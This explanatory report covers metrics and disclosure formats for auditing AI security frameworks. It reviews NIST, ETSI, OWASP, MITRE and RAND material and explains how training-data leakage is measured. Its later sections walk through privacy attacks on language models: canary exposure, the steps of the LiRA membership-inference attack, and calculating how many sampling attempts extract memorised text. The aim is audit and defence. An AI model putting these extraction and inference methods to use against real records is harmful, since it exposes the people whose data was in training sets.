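# Standardised Metrics and Disclosure Formats for AI Security Frameworks

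## What makes a security framework auditable?

An AI security framework is a published set of principles, threats or controls for protecting AI systems against attack. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a filter that strips phone numbers out of a chatbot's replies. Many bodies publish frameworks, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the security non-profit OWASP. A framework is auditable if an outsider can check whether an organisation meets it and a second outsider with the same material would reach the same answer.

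Naming risks is not enough to make a framework auditable. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) cite a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies (catalogues that name and sort what can go wrong) and find that almost all go no further. They regard a taxonomy that nobody can turn into a test as a glossary. They work for an auditing firm with its own method to promote, but readers can easily check the complaint by seeing whether any given entry can be tested as written.

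Information security already has settled definitions for some of the terms. The NIST guide *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) reserves the word "measure" for a number that keeps its meaning outside the exercise that produced it. For example, "2% of authorised accounts belong to former employees" is a measure, but "Level 3 maturity" is not, because the 3 stands for a bundle of qualities. The guide defines a metric as a measure or other result that an organisation tracks against a target. Leakage is the escape of information that should stay confidential, and a leakage metric is a defined procedure for calculating a number from attempts to extract that information.

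Disclosure means reporting such numbers, and other security facts, to people outside the organisation. A disclosure format fixes the fields so that readers can compare reports. Those readers want assurance, which NIST defines as grounds for justified confidence in a claim. A note to the definition adds that assurance usually attaches to specific claims and depends on credible evidence. On that reading, people can have assurance that a chatbot does or does not do some stated thing, but not that it is "secure".

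### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines international terms for checking whether something meets stated requirements. It classifies checks by who performs them and what interest they have in the product. In a first-party check, or self-assessment, the organisation that provides the product examines it. A check by a consultant whom that organisation hires and controls is also first-party. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a hospital that examines a chatbot before buying it. This category also includes consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest. ISO uses "certification" to mean written assurance from such an independent body, and does not issue certificates itself.

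An AI company knows its own system best but also has the most reason to judge it leniently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow the scope of a check or sign off early to meet a release date. Outside assessors do not face that pressure, but they often see only the public product. Customers want accurate findings but can rarely see more than the vendor allows, and each customer has to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue for independent auditors who have deep, secure access to non-public information and whose findings many customers can share.

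### The audit chain

ISO/IEC defines an audit as collecting information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. Those requirements have to exist before the audit begins so that the auditor knows what to collect. But a specified requirement is only a "need or expectation that is stated", in detail or in general terms, so even "Protect personal data in outputs" qualifies.

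The same vocabulary lets inspectors apply general requirements by professional judgement. That works best where the professionals share a settled practice, which AI security does not have yet. In January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Until they do, what inspectors would otherwise decide by judgement has to be written down. The written version has six parts, each linked to the next: a requirement, a threat model, a test, a measured value, a rule for deciding, and evidence that someone else can check. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can afford.

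Suppose two honest auditors are checking an online shop's support chatbot, which looks up orders. The shop has signed up to a framework containing the (invented) line "protect personal data in outputs".

The two auditors immediately disagree about what the line covers. A customer's home address is surely personal data. The sales director's email address, which the shop prints on its own website, may or may not be. An auditor who counts it as personal data will find leaks that the other doesn't, and the other will report none.

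The line also doesn't mention an attacker. One auditor might play a curious customer who types fifty polite questions, while another plays a fraudster with a script, a list of real names and a week to spare. Each reaches a correct verdict, but only about the attacker they imagined. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* closes this gap for ordinary systems by defining the purpose of an assessment as determining whether controls are strong enough against the attackers an organisation has identified. By contrast, Schroeder and colleagues' template for documenting a security measure has fields for scope, formula, target, evidence and date, but none for the attacker. A patching rate can be documented without that field, but a leakage rate can't, because it depends on the attacker.

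Even if both auditors settle on the fraudster, they will write different prompts, stop after different numbers of attempts, and perhaps test different versions of the chatbot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, offers guidance for outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026). The document tells them to define what they are measuring before they test, design the procedure around that, and record each change with its reason and effect. But it does not cover adversarial probing or the interpretation of results, the two areas where a security auditor most needs help.

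The measured value can be ambiguous even when nobody disputes the test. Suppose the fraudster makes ten attempts on each of 20 customer records, and six of the 200 attempts succeed, each on a different record. The chatbot has leaked data in 3% of attempts and for 30% of customers. A report could give either figure from the same log.

The line sets no limit, so whoever picks one after seeing the 3% result can decide whether it passes. Finally, the shop may hand over only a slide with "3%" on it. Without the prompts, replies, version number and scoring method, a later auditor can't recount the leaks or repeat the test.

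### What can leak

"Personal data in outputs" also fails to distinguish between two different failures, and it omits others that never appear in an output. Information can leak from an AI system in four main ways.

- Training data: a model recites a private person's phone number that it picked up from a web page during training.
- Material in the model's context, meaning the text it has in front of it while answering: a support chatbot reads out the delivery address from another customer's order.
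- The model itself: an intruder copies the file of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can then run it at home.
- Network traffic or timing: an eavesdropper on a café's wireless network cannot read an encrypted chat, but guesses its topic from the size and rhythm of the data packets as the answer streams in.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the first two kinds of leakage separate tests and thresholds, even when the same kind of personal detail leaks. A person who types an address into a chat has some awareness of the exposure, while a person whose address was in the training data has none. Brundage and colleagues list theft of the model and theft of user data together as information-security risks. The weak point in those cases may be a server or an employee's password, which prompting the model will not reveal. A good result on one kind of leakage is therefore not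 evidence about the other three.

### Reading the numbers

Some leakage tests produce guesses, which can be wrong in two ways. In membership inference, an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. For a model trained on an HIV clinic's files, membership itself is a secret. Suppose a tester runs the attack on 1,000 records that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not, and it flags 300 of the first group and 50 of the second as members. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, here 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags, here 5%. Neither rate means much alone, because an attack that always answers "member" has a true-positive rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

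Metrics with the same name can have different definitions. Schroeder and colleagues define the false positive rate as the proportion of positive reports that are wrong, which in the example is 50 out of 350, or 14%. Attack research usually defines it as the proportion of non-members flagged as members, which gives 5%. The gap widens when members are rare. With 100,000 non-members instead of 1,000, the same attack would flag about 5,000 of them, and about 94% of its positive reports would be wrong, while the usual false positive rate would still be 5%. Readers therefore need the formula for a rate as well as its name.

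A measured leak rate also depends partly on chance. A confidence interval is a range around a measured value, computed by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The auditor who typed fifty polite questions and saw no leak has measured a rate of 0%, but the exact 95% interval extends to about 7%. A thousand attempts without a leak would lower that upper limit to about 0.4%. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which ten tries at the same record are not. NIST's *New Report*, which announces guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, lists implicit assumptions and inaccurate uncertainty estimates among the faults found in common ways of reporting benchmark results. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling, not for what a cleverer attack would find.

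### The requirement, rewritten

With those pieces, the shop's line can become one that two auditors could both apply. The 1% limit and the other figures are invented, like the original line.

| Link | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The support chatbot must not show one customer another customer's home address, phone number or email address. |
| Threat model | The attacker wants those details, has an ordinary account, knows the target's full name, can send 20 text messages per target and has no inside access. |
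| Test | On a copy of the live system, the tester loads 1,000 invented customer records and runs one conversation against each, with the attack scripts and model settings in the annex. |
| Measured value | The share of the 1,000 records for which at least one of the three details appears in a reply, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. |
| Rule for deciding | The system passes if the upper end of the two-sided exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for that share is below 1%. The first complete run decides. |
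| Evidence | The tester keeps the system version, the date, all prompts and replies, and the scoring code, and gives them to any later auditor. |

Under this rule, a system passes with three leaking records out of 1,000 and fails with four, and anyone who rescores the log must get the same verdict. Rerunning the test can give a different verdict because chatbots vary their replies. A system with a true leakage rate of 0.35% would pass only about half of its reruns, so the text specifies which run counts.

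Auditors can agree on the result of a test that is flawed. The scoring would miss a phone number that the chatbot spells out in words, for example, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. The attack scripts in the annex are a harder problem, because a shop that can read them can tune the chatbot to refuse exactly those attacks. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against that kind of gaming. Keeping the scripts among auditors would help, but the shop could then not fully check for itself whether it meets the requirement. Some people may also think 1% is far too generous for home addresses, but they can dispute the figure because it is stated.

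### Process evidence and outcome evidence

The rewritten requirement is about what happens when someone attacks the chatbot. Much auditing checks whether the organisation did what it undertook to do. It relies on process evidence, such as a signed privacy policy, a register of staff training or a record that engineers switched on a filter, which shows that people followed a procedure. Outcome evidence shows how the system performed under attack. Schroeder and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between implementation measures, such as the percentage of systems with an approved security plan, and effectiveness measures, which evaluate how well the controls work.

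NIST's three assessment methods are examine, interview and test. Examining documents and interviewing staff yield mostly evidence about process, but testing does not guarantee evidence about outcomes. For example, NIST (2016) describes automated checks that compare the desired state with the actual state. If the desired state is that a filter is on, the check passes whenever the filter is on, even if the filter lets through what it should block.

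The draft of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) warned against treating assessments as checklists, simple pass/fail results or paperwork for inspections. An assessor should find out how far controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome, and NIST kept that aim in the final version. The warning about pass/fail results also applies to the rewritten requirement. A bare "pass" doesn't show whether there were no leaks or three, so assessors should report the measured value with the verdict.

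Outcome evidence is only as informative as the attack used to produce it. Schroeder and colleagues observe that a badly designed phishing test, in which an organisation sends its own staff fake emails, can produce a better score while giving less information about whether they would spot a good fake. Similarly, testing a chatbot with fifty polite questions can produce a good score but gives little information about whether it would withstand a serious attack. Outcome evidence also applies only to the version tested, which the operator may replace next week. A rule requiring a fresh test before any new version goes live is process evidence, and it applies to future versions too. An auditor may have little besides process evidence when assessing protection against theft of the model itself, because few companies will let an outsider make 1,000 attempts to steal their weights. The auditor instead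 reads the access logs, asks who holds the keys, and perhaps stages one break-in.

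## What do current AI security frameworks require, and can it be checked?

A security standard for AI has to define what needs protection, which threats it faces and how much protection is adequate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls on standards writers to define all three in measurable terms. The main frameworks cover assets and threats at length but mostly leave each organisation to decide how much protection is adequate, which is what an auditor most needs to know.

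### NIST's guidance

NIST's guidance varies in detail, and most of the detailed material is still in draft. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, covers all kinds of AI risk under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, and NIST says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the accompanying playbook as apply to them. An auditor would therefore have little basis for failing an organisation that ignored most of the playbook.

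The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework is a list of outcomes, such as "Users, services, and hardware are authenticated". For each outcome, the draft adds points to consider when securing AI systems, defending with AI and resisting attackers who use AI. It also proposes a priority from 1 to 3, which helps an organisation decide what to work on first but doesn't measure how well anything works. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller draft for later that year.

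More specific guidance should come from control overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, adapted to one kind of system. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, uses "Super Intelligence" in its title, the term that a September 2026 executive order prescribes for AI in federal agencies. NIST plans overlays for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. In late October 2026, the newest draft on the page was still a January annotated outline for predictive AI.

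*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) examines threats to the computers, storage and networks in AI data centres. The draft, SP 800-239, was open for comment until 25 September 2026. It offers basic recommendations and lays the groundwork for later guidelines. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a related initiative. One threat it covers is distillation, in which an attacker collects a model's replies and trains a smaller model on them. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, the draft advises that data centres "must strive to detect and mitigate such attacks". An auditor could not check whether a data centre strives to do this, but could check what share of staged distillation attempts it detects.

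### ETSI's baseline requirements

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, comes closer to a list that an auditor could work through. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Each is divided into numbered provisions, most of which name who must act, such as the developer or the company that operates the system. ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformance.

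ETSI's standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under provision 5.2.5-4, the closest to a leakage test, developers "should" evaluate a model's outputs to ensure that users can't reverse-engineer its training data or other non-public aspects, so a developer could skip that evaluation and still conform. Provision 5.2.5-1 makes security testing in general compulsory, but it requires only that the testing take place, whatever the result.

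ETSI also requires developers and operators to analyse threats, and recommends that the analysis cover membership inference. It then has operators choose controls in light of cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". Two shops with identical support chatbots could therefore both conform while accepting very different leakage rates.

### Attack catalogues and RAND's attackers

Other frameworks are organised around attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with a numbered list of mitigations. OWASP ranks ten leading risks for applications built on large language models, and issued a new edition in August 2026. ISO/IEC 27090:2026 gives international guidance on security threats to AI systems. It sets no requirements, so organisations that want an ISO-based certificate turn to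 ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how they manage AI. All of these help an auditor write a threat model, but none specifies how much resistance to an attack is enough.

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND took a different approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They define five security levels by the attacker that a system could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals who attack whatever looks easy.
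- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5: those agencies' top-priority operations.

They also describe each attacker's resources. At Level 3, the attacker is roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. ETSI, by comparison, requires "proportionate protections" for confidential weights but doesn't specify which attacker they should be proportionate to.

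RAND's levels provide the threat model that most frameworks lack, but whether defences "could probably stop" an attacker is still a judgement. An assessor can test a Level 2 claim by hiring a few professionals to attempt a theft, but no audit can reproduce a state's top-priority operation, so a Level 5 claim has to depend on expert opinion about whether the defences would hold.

### Eight provisions, sorted

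The table sorts six provisions from ETSI's standard and two outcomes from the draft Cyber AI Profile by the minimum work needed to give an auditor a meaningful answer.

| Provision | What it asks for | How to check it | What the auditor still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI 5.2.2-4 | Publish a clear and accessible policy on reporting vulnerabilities | Documents | What counts as clear |
| ETSI 5.2.4-1.2 | Release cryptographic hashes for model components that others receive | Documents | Which files count as components |
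| ETSI 5.2.2-3 | Keep non-public training data only in training and development environments | Configuration | Whether logs and backups count |
| NIST PR.AA-05 | Set, enforce and review access permissions, with no more access than each role needs | Configuration | What each role needs |
| ETSI 5.2.2-2 | Apply controls that mitigate attacks through the API, such as rate limits | Configuration | How low a limit must be |
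| ETSI 5.1.2-2 | Design and build systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Test with a number | Which attacks, how many attempts, what pass mark |
| ETSI 5.2.5-4 | Evaluate outputs so that users can't reverse-engineer training data | Test with a number | Which attacker, and how much recovered text is too much |
| NIST PR.DS-10 | Protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data in use | Test with a number | Which data, which attacker, what leakage rate |

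No provision in the ETSI standard, including these eight, specifies a metric or a threshold. This omission predates AI security standards. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) cites its authors' earlier review of security standards, which found that the standards generally encourage metrics but don't usually propose a specific set.

Some provisions can be checked without a numerical metric. For example, a cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the fingerprint. An auditor can download a model component, recompute its hash and compare it with the published one, and a second auditor would get the same result. A match shows that the file is authentic, but a model with a matching hash can still leak data.

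The rate limit is harder to classify. An inspector can confirm that it exists by reading the settings, but only a test would show whether it mitigates attacks, as the provision requires. A limit of 60 requests a minute, for example, allows 86,400 a day. At 20 messages per target, a fraudster with a script could work through 4,320 customers a day.

A yes-or-no check isn't enough for data in use because, as Megas and colleagues write in the draft profile, AI "always has the potential to leak sensitive data" to which it has access. They contrast a conventional database query, which lets the operator tightly control which records come back, with an AI system that searches by meaning, which is harder to control because a loosely related question may bring up a record that nobody intended to share. If some leakage is always possible, "protected" has to mean "leaks no more than a stated amount",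 and the draft doesn't give an amount.

Checking documents is becoming easier. In August 2026 NIST drafted a guide to using AI for this work, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. One sample prompt has an AI system compare an organisation's policies with the Cybersecurity Framework and mark each area as aligned, partially aligned, misaligned or not addressed. NIST stresses that the examples are not an assurance method.

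### An attempt to score the frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) audited NIST's AI RMF 1.0, the UK data protection regulator's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read the documents line by line for "security concerns", meaning any recommendation that could compromise security if an organisation followed it as written. They found 136: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. (One table in the paper swaps the NIST and ALTAI figures.) Four industry experts then reviewed a subset, mostly concerns with high ratings, and each concern needed the support of at least three of them to be kept.

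The researchers sorted the concerns by root cause: data vulnerabilities, unenforceable controls, under-defined processes and ambiguous specifications. They rated each concern's likelihood from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, and multiplied the two to get a risk score. They derived four indices from these ratings and root-cause labels.

| Index | Calculation | NIST AI RMF | UK toolkit | ALTAI |
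|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index | Average risk score per concern | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Each cause's share of the total risk score, averaged over the causes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | Each cause's share of concerns times its share of the risk score, added up | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Share of concerns with a high or extremely high rating | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |

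The paper's headline result is that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed, but that figure is the share of problems on the researchers' list that they rated high or extremely high. The calculation doesn't include whether a framework addresses a risk. The share is also uncertain, because the paper counts 19 extremely high and 30 high problems out of 78 for NIST, or 63%, while its discussion section gives 56.41%. The same recount gives 63% for the UK toolkit and 61% for ALTAI, so the three barely differ. The percentages may conflict because the paper defines "high" twice, once with a lookup table and once with a formula.

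The average Root Cause Vulnerability Score does not measure security. The scores are shares of a total, so they add up to 1 and their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes with concerns. NIST and the UK toolkit had concerns under all four causes and score 0.25. ALTAI scores 0.33, the worst result, because the experts rejected its only unenforceable control, which left it with concerns under three causes instead of four.

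The Attack Vector Potential Index measures how concentrated a framework's concerns are under one cause and, despite its name, doesn't involve attackers either. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares reproduces all three published values. For ALTAI, with 19, 5 and 4 concerns under its three causes, the sum is (19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² = 0.51. By this formula, ten more data vulnerabilities in ALTAI would have improved its score to about 0.40.

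The Risk Severity Index does measure something, but it depends heavily on the raters. Suppose they had judged 13 of ALTAI's 28 concerns, all of "critical" severity (3 out of 4), to be one step more likely. ALTAI's average would have risen by about 1.4 points, more than the gap between it and NIST. The raters agreed closely on whether a passage contained a concern, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Those scores don't cover likelihood or severity, where the raters settled differences by discussion. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that four experts are few.

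Their examples are more reliable than their indices because anyone can check them against the texts. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" and ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection, but neither defines its term. The UK toolkit advises organisations to consult their data protection officer about the lawful basis for processing data. The researchers first considered this advice too vague to enforce, but the experts persuaded them that it can be checked as a process, because an organisation can document the consultation and an auditor can ask for the record.

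### What a crosswalk proves

Organisations often face several frameworks at once, and a crosswalk helps by matching the entries in one to those in another. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published in September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST, ISO and MITRE. A company that follows one of these frameworks can look up which vulnerabilities its controls relate to and which have no matching control. If the crosswalk is complete, a missing match is fairly good evidence of a gap in the framework.

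A match is weaker evidence, because it shows only that somebody judged two entries to be about the same thing. For example, *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) pairs OWASP's "Unbounded Consumption" with the ATLAS technique "Denial of AI Service" in a small crosswalk. Both entries cover attackers who overload a system, but OWASP's also covers attackers who run up the owner's computing bill or copy the model through repeated queries. A company that had dealt only with overload could cite the match to claim it had covered the whole OWASP entry.

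Matches can also be too broad to use. For data in use, one reference in the draft Cyber AI Profile is "OWASP (all)". The links also tend to be circular. ETSI has mapped its standard to NIST's profile (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026). The profile cites OWASP and ATLAS, and OWASP's crosswalk refers back to NIST. If neither of two matched entries has a threshold, the match can't supply one. It also doesn't show that the company has put either control in place, or that the control works.

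### The case for leaving numbers out

Framework writers have good reasons to describe outcomes without setting numeric limits. The draft Cyber AI Profile covers chatbots, search engines, fraud detectors and systems that balance loads on a power grid. A limit on customer records leaked per thousand conversations would suit a chatbot but be meaningless for a power grid system. Megas and colleagues also leave "AI" undefined so that the profile stays useful as the field changes.

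More specific frameworks also cover less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looks for gaps in existing standards, but only for single-owner, single-tenant data centres that train frontier models. The paper warns that the problem becomes "fractal" as more kinds of hardware, ownership and use are included.

Numerical thresholds also go out of date. A pass mark based on last year's attack scripts may reveal little about how a system handles this year's attacks, while a requirement to "withstand adversarial attacks" will still make sense in ten years. A committee choosing a metric would also have had few good options, at least in older security work. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* cites research from before 2022 that found hardly any security metric with a solid theoretical basis or empirical support.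 Putting a poor metric in a standard could be worse than having none, since companies would work to improve the score whether or not it made anyone safer.

These arguments are strongest while a framework is voluntary. An organisation that uses the Cyber AI Profile to plan its own work can decide for itself what "protected" means. But voluntary frameworks can become mandatory. The lawyers on Mondaq note that federal contractors already have to implement SP 800-53, and they expect that the data-centre guidance may enter procurement terms too. Once a contract depends on a framework's wording, the buyer and the supplier need to agree on whether the supplier has met it.

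The arguments also count more against setting one universal number in the framework than against requiring developers to report a number at all. ETSI could keep the wording "withstand adversarial attacks" and require each developer to state which attacker it tested against, what it measured and what limit it had set beforehand. The power-grid operator and the online shop would report different things. The framework's wording could still last ten years, even if the attack scripts changed every few months.

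## How is leakage of training data measured?

ETSI's standard leaves developers to choose their own test for whether a model leaks its training data. Researchers have devised several tests, each with its own metric. Depending on the test, a leak may be a customer's address in the model's output, a sign that the customer's record was in the training data, or any effect of that record on the model. The tests also differ in how much access and computing power they require.

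Most of the tests start from the probabilities a language model assigns to text. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. Testers often convert this into a loss, a number that is low when the model predicts the text well. Loss tends to be lower on text the model was trained on.

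### Canary exposure

A canary is a made-up secret that a tester plants in the training data. Suppose the online shop fine-tunes a small language model on its old support chats, meaning that it continues the model's training on that narrower set of text. Beforehand, it adds the line "The warehouse door code is 482913". The digits are random, so the model can't predict them except by memorising them. After training, the tester computes the probability of the line with each of the million possible codes and ranks the codes from most to least probable. The canary's exposure is:

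exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

For a six-digit code, the first term is log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9. If the planted code ranks first, the second term is 0 and the exposure is 19.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, the second term is about 10, so the exposure is about 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when trying codes in the model's order. At rank 1,000, the attacker needs 1,000 guesses, compared with an average of about 500,000 without the model.

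If a model learned nothing from its canaries, their ranks would be random. Their exposure would average about 1.4 bits, and about one canary in a thousand would reach 10 bits. An exposure of 10 bits is therefore strong evidence of memorisation when only one canary is tested, but a tester who plants several thousand and reports only the highest exposure could get 10 bits by luck.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced exposure in 2019, and it became a standard diagnostic for language models, according to *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026). The tester has to plant the canary before training and read the model's probabilities afterwards. For longer secrets, testers compare the canary with a random sample of alternatives, because they cannot score every possibility (for example, all 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers).

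Kouam and colleagues show that the metric stops working for models that predict where a person will go next. A chatbot can do its job without a door code, so a high probability for the right code is a clear sign of memorisation. But a commuter's regular trip to a clinic is private and also what a mobility model is supposed to learn. There is also no obvious list of alternatives to rank the trip against, since random locations make implausible trips that any model would rank low. The researchers instead compare each person's trips with those of other people who have similar habits.

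Exposure also depends on the number of possible secrets. A four-digit code that ranks first has an exposure of 13.3 bits, while a six-digit code that ranks first has 19.9, although the model has memorised both equally thoroughly. A report that gives exposure in bits should therefore also give the number of possible secrets.

### Membership inference

Exposure applies to planted secrets, while membership inference can test real records. Early studies often summarised an attack by its average accuracy, the share of all its guesses that are right. Two invented attacks, each tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, show what this hides:

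| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 550 | 450 | 55% |
| Attack B | 100 | 1 | 55% |

Attack A is barely better than chance for any given person. Attack B flags few people, but it is almost always right about those it flags. If the records come from an HIV clinic, Attack B has exposed 100 patients. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate separates the two, because Attack B identifies 10% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues argued for reporting results this way when they introduced an attack called LiRA in 2022.

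Government guidance has since adopted the metric. GovTech Singapore's *Measuring Privacy Risks* uses a false-positive rate of 0.1% as its example and treats a high true-positive rate at that level as a severe, practical vulnerability. It also lists the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, it can, like accuracy, hide an attack that identifies a few people with certainty.

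LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack, compares how models behave with and without a given record:

1. The tester collects a pool of records that includes the one in question, and trains many "shadow" or reference models on random halves of the pool. Each record ends up in the training data of about half the models.
2. The tester computes every reference model's loss on the record.
3. The tester fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on the record and another to the losses of those that didn't.
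4. The tester computes the target model's loss on the record and reads off how likely that loss is under each curve.
5. The tester divides the first likelihood by the second, and flags the record as a member if the ratio is above a threshold.

Suppose the curves are centred on losses of 2.0 for models trained on the record and 2.6 for models that were not, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target model's loss is 2.1, that loss is about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the record. The tester sets a threshold for this ratio so that, for example, only 0.1% of known non-members exceed it. If the curves are accurate, no other test based on the same loss can identify more members at that false-positive rate. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) applies this statistical result to LiRA.

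The reference models correct for text that is easy to predict anyway. Almost any model has a low loss on a nursery rhyme, so a low loss doesn't show that a particular copy was in the training data. Training the reference models is also the most compute-intensive part of the attack. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters each, to find out how well LiRA works on language models. They used 128 reference models per attack because doubling that to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

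The AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size when training passed through the data once, as is typical. More passes made the attack stronger, and for one model the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Fine-tuning on a small dataset often involves several passes, so the shop's old chats may be easier to detect than a web page in a large model's original training data.

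LiRA's results for individual records are less stable than its averages. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the records LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates changed from run to run, though its ranking of records by vulnerability was more stable. LiRA also lost much of its advantage against models trained with standard techniques to limit overfitting. An auditor could reasonably use LiRA to choose which records to investigate, but a single run is weak grounds for telling a particular patient that the model has exposed them.

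Some attacks need less computation than LiRA. RMIA needs only one or two reference models, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes its power as comparable to LiRA's, although Hayes and colleagues found LiRA more effective on their models. Attacks that use no reference models often do no better than guessing. Some studies have reported AUCs of about 0.8 for them, but these studies used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. An attack can do well on that test by detecting how old a text is.

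### Extraction

Extraction goes further than membership inference because it reveals what a record contains. In the standard test, evaluators take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The extraction rate is the share of passages the model completes exactly. Developers often report this rate when they release a new model.

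The test usually makes one attempt per passage and has the model choose the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss a leak. In one example, the model got the first 36 tokens right, but it ranked the correct 37th token second most probable, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and never recovered the rest. Many chatbots instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. With this method, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage on each attempt.

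An attacker can simply try again. Let q be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To make that chance at least p, the attacker needs:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For q = 16.2% and p = 90%, the formula gives 13.03, so the attacker needs 14 attempts. The standard test would have recorded this passage as safe. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that the same formula works for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over a series of steps instead of writing it from left to right.

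Testers who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate q without repeated sampling, because q is the product of the probabilities of the correct tokens. If the model assigns 90% to each of the 50 correct tokens, q is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and testers would need 446 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the passage. Greedy decoding would produce the same passage on the first attempt, since every correct token is the model's first choice. Testers therefore need to report the sampling settings as well as n and p.

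El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, used this method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download. They cut four books into overlapping 100-token windows and computed q for each. Their charts include every window with a q of at least 0.1%. At 0.1%, an attacker needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting the window. Whether that is a realistic threat depends on the attacker. Hayes and colleagues deliberately leave n and p open, but suggest basing n on how many queries an attacker can make, which the operator can restrict with a rate limit.

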